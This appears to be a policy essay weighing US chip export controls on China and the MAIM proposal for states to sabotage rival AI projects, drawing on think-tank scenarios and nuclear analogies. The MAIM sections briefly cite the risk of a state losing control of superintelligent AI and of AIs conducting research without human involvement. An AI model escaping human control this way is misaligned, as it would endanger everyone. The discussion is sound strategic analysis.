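Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power in 2030 under either policy. China then has 6 units if the gap is 17x, 20 if it is 5x, and 33 if it is 3x. A successful expansion and loose access to American chips each add about 14 units to China's total.

The assumption about the expansion most favourable to the backfire argument is that tight controls cause it to succeed, while loose ones would have prevented it. Even then, China has 20 units in 2030 under either policy. In 2027 it has only 8 under tight controls, compared with 14 under loose ones. Because 5x is a rounded figure, China's 2030 total could be up to a fifth higher under one policy than under the other, but the projections don't show which.

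The controls are unlikely to matter that much. If they raised the chance of a successful expansion from 30 to 70 per cent, China could expect about 16 units in 2030 under tight controls and 24 under loose ones.

There are good reasons to think tight controls would speed up China's own chip effort to some extent. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Tao quotes, said that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the shift to domestic chips. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that export controls helped convince Chinese policymakers and firms that self-sufficiency "was no longer optional". But being determined to make its own chips doesn't give China the high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines it needs to do so. IFP notes that Huawei doesn't plan to match the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest, and it expects China to make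 such chips at only 1 to 4 per cent of the American volume.

Rhodium Group thinks the United States probably won't follow either policy consistently, because it fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. That could be the worst outcome for the United States. Half-enforced controls would give Beijing a reason to expand its chip industry while Chinese companies kept getting American chips, and the gap might be closer to 3x than 5x.

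### After 2030

Rhodium's scenarios end in 2030, when the backfire argument starts to become plausible. Between 2027 and 2030, China's computing power grows faster than America's by 34 per cent a year if tight controls cause the expansion, and by 12 per cent a year if controls are loose and the expansion is weak. The table extends both trends to 2032.

| China's units for every 100 in the US | Tight controls, successful expansion | Loose controls, weak expansion |
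|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 14 |
| 2030 | 20 | 20 |
| 2032, if the trends continue | 36 | 25 |

On these figures, the controls would have backfired by 2032. The extrapolation is crude, and China may find it much harder to grow from 20 units to 36 than from 8 to 20. The United States could also tighten its controls on chipmaking tools. But China might have its own extreme-ultraviolet machines by then, and it would benefit more from them if it already had a large chip industry.

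Under tight controls, nearly all of the 20 units in 2030 would be in China, mostly on Chinese chips. Under loose controls, about 14 of them would depend on permission that the United States could withdraw.

### Projections with other assumptions

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects a much larger gap by comparing Huawei's yearly output with Nvidia's. It assumes Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even so, the total computing power of Huawei's yearly output falls from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 4 and then 2, because Nvidia sells more chips each year and its chips get faster.

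The Council's 2 per cent share is equivalent to a 50x gap. This is compatible with Rhodium's 12x for the same year because the Council counts one Chinese company's new chips, while Rhodium counts everything Chinese firms can use, including American chips they bought years ago.

The Council called its assumptions "very aggressive", since 800,000 was double the highest public estimate for 2025, but they were roughly right by Epoch AI's estimates. Huawei did make that many, and its computing power in 2026 is close to the 4 per cent of Nvidia's that the Council projected.

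*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the American think tank IAPS, examines a looser policy than Rhodium's. It calculates that if the United States sold China as many H200s as its rules allow, China's total processing power would be more than 250 per cent above the level projected for 2026. An increase of that size would cut a gap of 6x to about 1.7x. Exports at the limit would give China far more computing power than the rentals in Rhodium's scenario, so "loose controls" can vary widely. Actual sales have been far below the limit, partly because Beijing discouraged them.

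### Why a few months might be decisive

How much China's shortage of computing power matters in 2027 depends on what AI can do by then. Leading developers already use AI to write code and design experiments. Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum from such uses to "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention. It thinks full self-improvement is not yet possible but may be close.

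The faster AI improves, the more a given lead is worth. If capability doubles every year, a developer six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If AI speeds up research so much that capability doubles every two months, the same six-month lead makes the developer eight times as capable.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks this speed-up has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is getting better at building the next generation of AI. He wants companies to slow down and use the time for safety work, and thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he doesn't want the United States to lose its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that the United States should maintain its export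 controls while seeking to coordinate with China on safety. If the United States slows itself down, he has another reason to want China slowed too.

Anthropic has argued that the first country to develop powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, "will gain a decisive strategic advantage". Amodei was more cautious in an essay quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025). He wrote that if China couldn't get millions of chips, the world would be unipolar "at least temporarily". He thought the lead might then last, because AI could help its owners build better AI.

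Parrack's analysis allows a rough estimate of how long tight controls would delay Chinese AI research. He suggests that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. By the same rule, having 8 units of computing power instead of 14 in 2027 would slow Chinese research by about 24 per cent. If that handicap shrank steadily to nothing by 2030, China would have lost about four months of research.

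Four months is much less than the year or two Amodei wants. He also proposes that companies be required to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Four months would cover one 90-day wait or two 60-day waits, and each new model would require another wait. Tight controls alone therefore can't provide enough time for much of a slowdown, although the United States also has its existing lead.

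Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because it could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own computing power and use the rest for safety and security. But he warns that the American lead in AI is "functionally illusory" if China can steal American models or copy them through distillation. In that case, denying China chips would gain the United States less than four months.

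### The case for keeping China dependent

Jensen Huang treats recursive self-improvement as a normal step in AI development. If he is right, a few months' lead in 2027 will matter little in 2035, and the United States would gain more by keeping China dependent on American chips. That would bring in revenue and let Washington threaten to cut off the supply. IFP warns, however, that selling China better chips would erode the American lead in computing power.

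Other critics doubt that a lead in AI is worth as much as Amodei believes. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in frontier models becomes military domination, and why models should count for more than factories, energy or engineering talent. These are fair questions for anyone who forecasts national power from a gap in computing power.

The argument for dependence is strongest for rented chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in a day, but nobody can take back an H200 that is already in China. In the loose scenario with a weak Chinese expansion, the United States could cut China's computing power from 20 units to about 6 by ending the rentals. Washington could let China rent chips until full self-improvement looked imminent, then stop. But it would have to recognise that moment early enough, and Chinese companies would keep any models they had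 already trained.

This plan also requires China to accept dependence on the United States. Beijing has already discouraged its companies from buying H200s, and would have more reason to distrust chips that the United States could switch off. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises American policies that assume governments will readily trade sovereignty for access to American technology. If China rented American chips and expanded its own industry anyway, the 2030 gap would be 3x, and the United States would have less to threaten China with.

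### Choosing a horizon

ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* says the dispute over export controls is fundamentally about timelines. Someone who expects the next two years to be decisive should judge the controls by China's position in 2027 or 2028, when tight controls leave it with much less computing power in every version of Rhodium's scenarios. Amodei could accept that the controls will give China a bigger chip industry in the 2030s and still support them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also says that democracies have only a "narrow window to pull ahead", and Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* sets its scenarios in 2028.

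Someone who expects AI to spread gradually should look at the 2030s instead. By the break-even formula, China needs a smaller speed-up to make up for lost time if the horizon is longer. Huang could therefore accept that the controls hurt China in 2027 and still oppose them. A longer horizon makes it possible for the controls to backfire, but they would do so only if they caused China's expansion to succeed and that expansion kept outpacing American growth after 2030.

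People who choose the short horizon should commit to a date by which they expect powerful AI. If it doesn't arrive by 2027 and supporters of tight controls then name 2029, and later 2031, they can always say that the decisive period is about to begin and never count the years in which the controls might backfire.

Someone who thought the decisive period was equally likely to be 2027 or 2032 would have to weigh about 40 per cent less Chinese computing power in 2027 against about 40 per cent more in 2032. The loss in 2027 follows directly from Rhodium's scenarios, but the gain in 2032 also assumes that China's expansion depends entirely on American policy and that its growth continues at the same rate.

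## Proposals to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government that thought a few months' lead in AI could be decisive might want to do more than withhold chips from a rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that it would sabotage the rival's project, and that fear of sabotage could stop either side from trying to dominate the other. Critics think sabotage would delay a project only briefly and give its owners reasons to hide it, speed it up and retaliate.

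No sabotage campaign of this kind is publicly known, so nobody can measure the effect of one. Both sides argue mainly by analogy with nuclear weapons, and their conclusions depend heavily on which episodes of nuclear history they choose.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other would have fired back.

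The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. The state might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to find both risks intolerable and to disable the state's AI project before it succeeds. Their main example of a project worth disabling is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs do AI research with no people involved. Rhodium Group calls this full recursive self-improvement.

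The threatened actions escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that escalating in steps gives the target several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough before trying harsher ones.

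Hendrycks and colleagues think that states would drift into this standoff anyway, but that it would be dangerous if left unmanaged. They want governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack and to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that states should avoid hardening their data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until governments can verify what the others are doing and no longer need threats.

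Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* finds it unclear whether the sabotage proposal is a forecast or a recommendation. It seems to be both. States might sabotage each other's AI projects even if this were unwise, so evidence that sabotage backfires would weaken the recommendation much more than the forecast.

### Deterring a project or delaying it

If the threat of sabotage deters a rival, no attack is needed. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents MAIM this way, arguing that states expecting sabotage may never try to seize AI supremacy. Iraq's response to Israel's bombing of its reactor is then mostly irrelevant, because it shows how a government responds to an attack rather than to a threat.

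But Hendrycks and Khoja also defend MAIM as a way to slow down a state that ignores the threat. Most of the evidence about backfire concerns attacks meant to cause this kind of delay.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an essay from the research organisation RAND, that the threat of sabotage might often fail. A state would lose its project whether it obeyed the threat or had the project wrecked for disobeying, so it may as well continue.

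To make this more precise, suppose winning the race is worth $V$ to the target, sabotage succeeds with probability $t$, and a failed attempt costs the target $C$ on top of the lost project. The threat deters only if

$$tC > (1-t)V$$

Let $C$ be the harm sabotage does to the target beyond ending its project. If sabotage works four times in five, $C$ must exceed a quarter of the value of winning to deter the target. If it works half the time, $C$ must exceed the whole value. If sabotage does no other harm, the threat can deter only if sabotage is certain to succeed. The prize in this argument is world domination, so even a quarter of its value is an enormous loss. MIRI therefore expects that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which is more likely to start a war.

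Defenders of these proposals reply that a complying state doesn't lose its whole AI program, because the threat applies only to the most dangerous research. It can keep developing medicines and selling chatbots, so it has something to lose by disobeying. This is a good answer to part of the objection, but it requires the two governments to roughly agree on which research is forbidden.

### Iran, tabletop games and the Gulf

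Hendrycks and Khoja say that people take the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and mutual assured destruction (MAD) too literally. MAD threatens revenge after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja instead compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

That comparison is much better evidence that a rival's program can be delayed than that it can be deterred. Two decades of threats did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. The air strikes of June 2025 wrecked its enrichment plants, but the attackers went to war again eight months later. The United States could also bomb Iran without much fear of retaliation against American cities, which it could not do with China.

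In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, often saw the players representing the United States and China covertly sabotage each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down but kept going. He had yet to see a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even air strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that this is a small sample. The outcome of such a game also depends on how effective its designers and players think sabotage is, so at best these games show that people who have thought about the problem don't expect sabotage to end the race.

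States have recently attacked data centres, though for reasons other than sabotaging a rival's AI project. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Analysts cited by the Washington Times (2026) say both countries attacked data centres in the region. One of these centres handled the banking transactions that reportedly paid Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Guards also reportedly threatened Stargate, an AI data centre in the Emirates, if the United States bombed Iran's electricity grid.

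None of these attacks aimed to slow a rival's AI research, so they aren't evidence of how a developer would respond to one that did. They do weaken one of Wildeford and Delaney's arguments, that governments regard missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. But hitting a commercial site in a small third country during a war is much less drastic than hitting one in China or the United States in peacetime. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that most American and Chinese data centres will be on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

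### Dispersing and hardening data centres

After the Osirak strike, Iraq scattered its nuclear work over secret sites, and Iran put a plant inside a mountain because it feared bombing. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI developers to do the same. They could move training to other sites after an attack, divide it among many data centres, or build underground. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls that he and his RAND colleagues didn't find the threat of attack credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

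Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily. Hendrycks and colleagues expect burying one to add years to its construction and multiply its cost. A state that buried its data centres anyway would have less money for chips and research, so the threat of sabotage alone would slow it down.

The nuclear record supports the defenders here. Iran's mountain plant at Fordow added little to the country's output at first, and Iraq's hidden program took a harder technical route. Hiding made both programs more difficult to destroy, but there is little sign that it sped them up.

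However, hardening a data centre protects it long after construction ends. A threat that delays the rival's construction by six months today may leave the attacker with no way to stop the project five years later. Dispersal could also become easier. Nobody has found a way to divide a large reactor among several sites, but engineers are working on training a single AI model that way, and they have commercial reasons to succeed.

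MAIM's critics at RAND want AI infrastructure to be more dispersed. Mazarr proposes hiding, spreading out and defending it so that no one can hope to disable it in a first strike. He argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because each side's confidence that its weapons would survive an attack kept the peace. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient.

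This disagreement leads to opposite advice about security. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should oppose the very strongest cybersecurity, because rivals need to see into AI projects and be able to disrupt them. But if a foreign government can easily get into a laboratory, it can also easily steal the laboratory's models. A policy that keeps projects vulnerable to sabotage could therefore help the weaker side catch up.

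### Racing because restraint brings no safety

A target has little reason to stop if it expects punishment whatever it does. MAIM has a version of this problem, since each government must believe that the other will hold back too. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. By the same logic, China would have little reason to trust an American promise to stop building it once China had stopped.

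Delaney thinks the United States and China could solve this by slowing down together. If China were sabotaging American projects while speeding up its own, the United States would probably escalate. But if China feared superintelligence enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own research. Mazarr would start with assurances instead of threats, such as a formal promise by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that they don't trust each other enough for promises alone to work.

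CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, recommends that American officials rehearse scenarios in which they might block a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. It also recommends that they prepare to steal the technology if China succeeds first, and that there be diplomatic channels on AI. A Chinese official who read these recommendations would have trouble finding anything China could do to avoid American interference.

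A state could also gain more from rushing to build superintelligence than from rushing to build a bomb. Mazarr and his colleagues argue that a state that achieves superintelligence before it is attacked could then prevent the attack. If so, the state is in danger until it finishes and safe afterward, so fear of an attack should make it hurry.

A target that wants to go faster may not be able to. Iraq's nuclear weapons effort was nearly dormant when Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, so Saddam could easily exceed its earlier pace. The leading American AI companies are already competing hard for customers and spending heavily, so fear of sabotage could speed them up much less. Osirak is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if China attacked American projects.

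The Israeli raid on Iraq may be a better guide to an American attack on China. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't yet the "North Star" for AI developers in China that it is in Silicon Valley. Much of Chinese policy concerns useful applications. Iraq was in a somewhat similar position before the raid. It had expertise and equipment but hadn't firmly decided what to do with them. An attack meant to keep China from AGI could convince its leaders to pursue it whatever it took. They would still face the shortage of chips and memory that limits them now, so a firmer decision would not bring AGI quickly.

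### What survives an attack

An AI model is a file, and its owner can keep copies in many places. MIRI points out that a developer whose training run is sabotaged can go back to the last good version. It also notes that Stuxnet damaged only a small share of Iran's centrifuges, and it expects AI companies to notice and contain an attack before it ruins most of their hardware. Wildeford and Delaney add that owners can rebuild data centres, and that a state could steal an advanced model instead of training one.

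Scientists in Iraq and Iran also kept their knowledge after the attacks. Knowledge would survive even better in AI, because models, unlike scientists, can be copied. But a developer still needs chips to run a model, just as Iran still needed centrifuges to enrich uranium, and an intelligence recursion would need an enormous number of chips. As Delaney notes, China's lack of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States.

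The damage from an attack depends on how soon the target can replace its chips. Suppose a country's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent growth rate of AI chip sales. An attack destroys some of that computing power, but new chips keep arriving on schedule and the country has somewhere to install them.

| Computing power destroyed | Time to regain the old level | Extra new chips needed to draw level after 1 year | After 2 years |
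|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 months | 13% | 4% |
| 50% | 5.3 months | 33% | 10% |
| 80% | 7.7 months | 53% | 15% |

The last two columns show how far deliveries would have to rise above the original plan to bring the country to where it would have been without the attack. A country that lost half its computing power would have to install a third more chips than planned to catch up within a year, but only a tenth more over two years. If it installed more than that, the attack would have backfired.

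A fast-growing AI program can recover easily from a single attack. A shocked government might well find the money for a tenth more chips, but it might not be able to get them. The United States could ask Nvidia to serve American customers first, while China depends on Huawei, which already sells every chip it can make. The same attack would probably set China back for longer, particularly if export controls kept it from buying replacements.

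The calculation covers only computing power, so it leaves out the months of research a developer would lose while its machines were down, and any staff killed in the attack. It also assumes one attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to keep attacking until the target stops. Repeated attacks could keep a country behind for as long as the attacker could find that country's data centres and was willing to continue.

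### Striking too early or too late

Sabotage can stop a dangerous project only if the attacker recognises it in time. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that governments can do this. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but they cannot photograph a new algorithm, which may matter just as much. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model, which needed much less infrastructure than comparable American models.

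A government might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough until it was too late. Arnold thinks each side would also worry about the other's mistakes. A side that expected to be attacked because it seemed close to success would have reason to attack first.

This resembles the theory of Debs and Monteiro, in which a state may strike without conclusive evidence because it can't be sure it would detect a secret buildup. Nuclear progress was easier to measure, at least while inspectors had access, since the IAEA could report that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent rather than 20. AI research has no agreed comparable measure. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls the difficulty of observing the critical threshold one of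 the most obvious limits of the nuclear analogy.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend fully autonomous AI research as a red line that would trigger sabotage if crossed. They say that in most projections this research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. MIRI thinks it could take much less time, and that waiting until AIs are doing the research leaves almost no margin for error. A developer could also automate a little more of its research each month without taking a step big enough to justify an attack.

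That second worry looks stronger now than in 2025 because, according to Dario Amodei, AI is already helping to build its successors. No government is known to have responded with sabotage. That may be because none thinks the line is close, or because nobody can tell where it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would lead it to retaliate with force, and nobody has brought down its power grid. This is a reasonable point, but everyone would notice if the grid went down. A vague threat is harder to enforce against AI research, because the building where it happens looks the same from outside whatever its computers are doing.

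Inspections would help, and defenders of sabotage hope that the threat of it will persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat isn't credible unless a state can detect the act it threatens to punish, and it can't do that until inspectors arrive. Attacks on nuclear programs have also made inspection harder. Iraq stopped relying on facilities that inspectors could see, and Iran has kept them out of its bombed plants since June 2025. If AI developers reacted in the same way, the first attack would deprive the attacker of much of the information it needed to decide on a second.

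Spying on a rival's program could speed up the spying country's own. Arnold warns that agents who monitor a rival's progress may also bring home its secrets. A defender of MAIM replied to Wildeford and Delaney that theft can be stabilising, because it narrows the gap between the two sides and leaves less reason for an attack. They can both be right, because theft makes the follower's AI more capable sooner, which a policy of denial tries to prevent, but also makes dominance by one side less likely.

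MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are easier to see, and if an attack at that stage failed, there would be more time to respond. In 2023, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed that countries should ban frontier AI development by treaty and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. But an earlier line would also delay useful AI, and a government would have to risk war over what most countries regard as an ordinary industry.

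### Retaliation

The public argument about attacking Chinese data centres became much more concrete in September 2026, when Stokes said at an online event that American agencies should work out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures against a Chinese breakthrough. The measures he discussed included military strikes on the data centres that train and run AGI, which he acknowledged could lead to full-scale war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called it reckless to risk war between nuclear powers over data centres that might be used for AGI.

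Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war, according to Yam News. He suggested hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States, and said China should keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. Hu doesn't speak for the government, and he said his purpose was to deter an attack. But his article shows how quickly a threat meant to deter can lead to a larger threat in response.

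Cyberattacks may be less dangerous. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's view that they "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wildeford and Delaney are less sure, since a 2018 US government review of nuclear policy said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

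Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. This answers the objection that the victim might not be able to identify the culprit, but not the objection that it might do so and retaliate. Their better argument is that a race for superintelligence could cause a war anyway, and that starting with minor sabotage gives both sides time to negotiate. But the time is useful only if the victim takes minor sabotage as a warning rather than as the start of a larger attack.

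Israel's peacetime raids on Iraq and Syria are poor precedents for sabotaging a rival's AI project because neither country could do Israel much harm in return. A closer precedent is the American plan to attack China's nuclear program in the 1960s, which the United States dropped partly because it feared a larger war. China is far better armed now. The selection problem in the nuclear evidence weakens the case for MAIM, because countries that carried out preventive attacks nearly always attacked weaker targets.

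Retaliation could leave the attacker relatively worse off, though it isn't backfire in the strict sense because it would not by itself speed up the target's program. If an attack delayed China's program by six months and China's retaliation delayed the American program by nine, the American lead would shrink by three months. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI might accept this because both countries would have slowed down, but someone who wants the United States to stay ahead would not.

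### Delaney's odds

Delaney breaks MAIM into three claims and estimates the probability of each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold.

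He describes this as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months, but by his own definitions the first two claims are enough for that, and together they have a 42 per cent chance of being true. The remaining 17 per cent covers cases in which China causes the delay and the United States continues anyway. Sabotage could backfire in these cases, because a determined target would try to make up for what it had lost.

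| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| No delay of six months from sabotage | 58% |
| Delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |
| Delay, and the United States carries on | 17% |

The numbers are one analyst's guesses, and the claims probably affect one another. For example, China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. The table also leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the United States believes the threat and never makes a bid.

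*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would make a preventive attack more likely. The newsletter Import AI sums up their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. Officials have to believe in powerful AI to take those threats seriously, but the same belief gives them a reason to strike first or to race.

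Mazarr doubts that the decisive moment will come. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and years earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single advance gives one country control over the rest. Sabotage would then have little to prevent, and the target would have years to recover and perhaps get further than it would have without the attack. But a six-month delay could matter a great deal if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about an intelligence recursion, and the target would have much less time to make it up.
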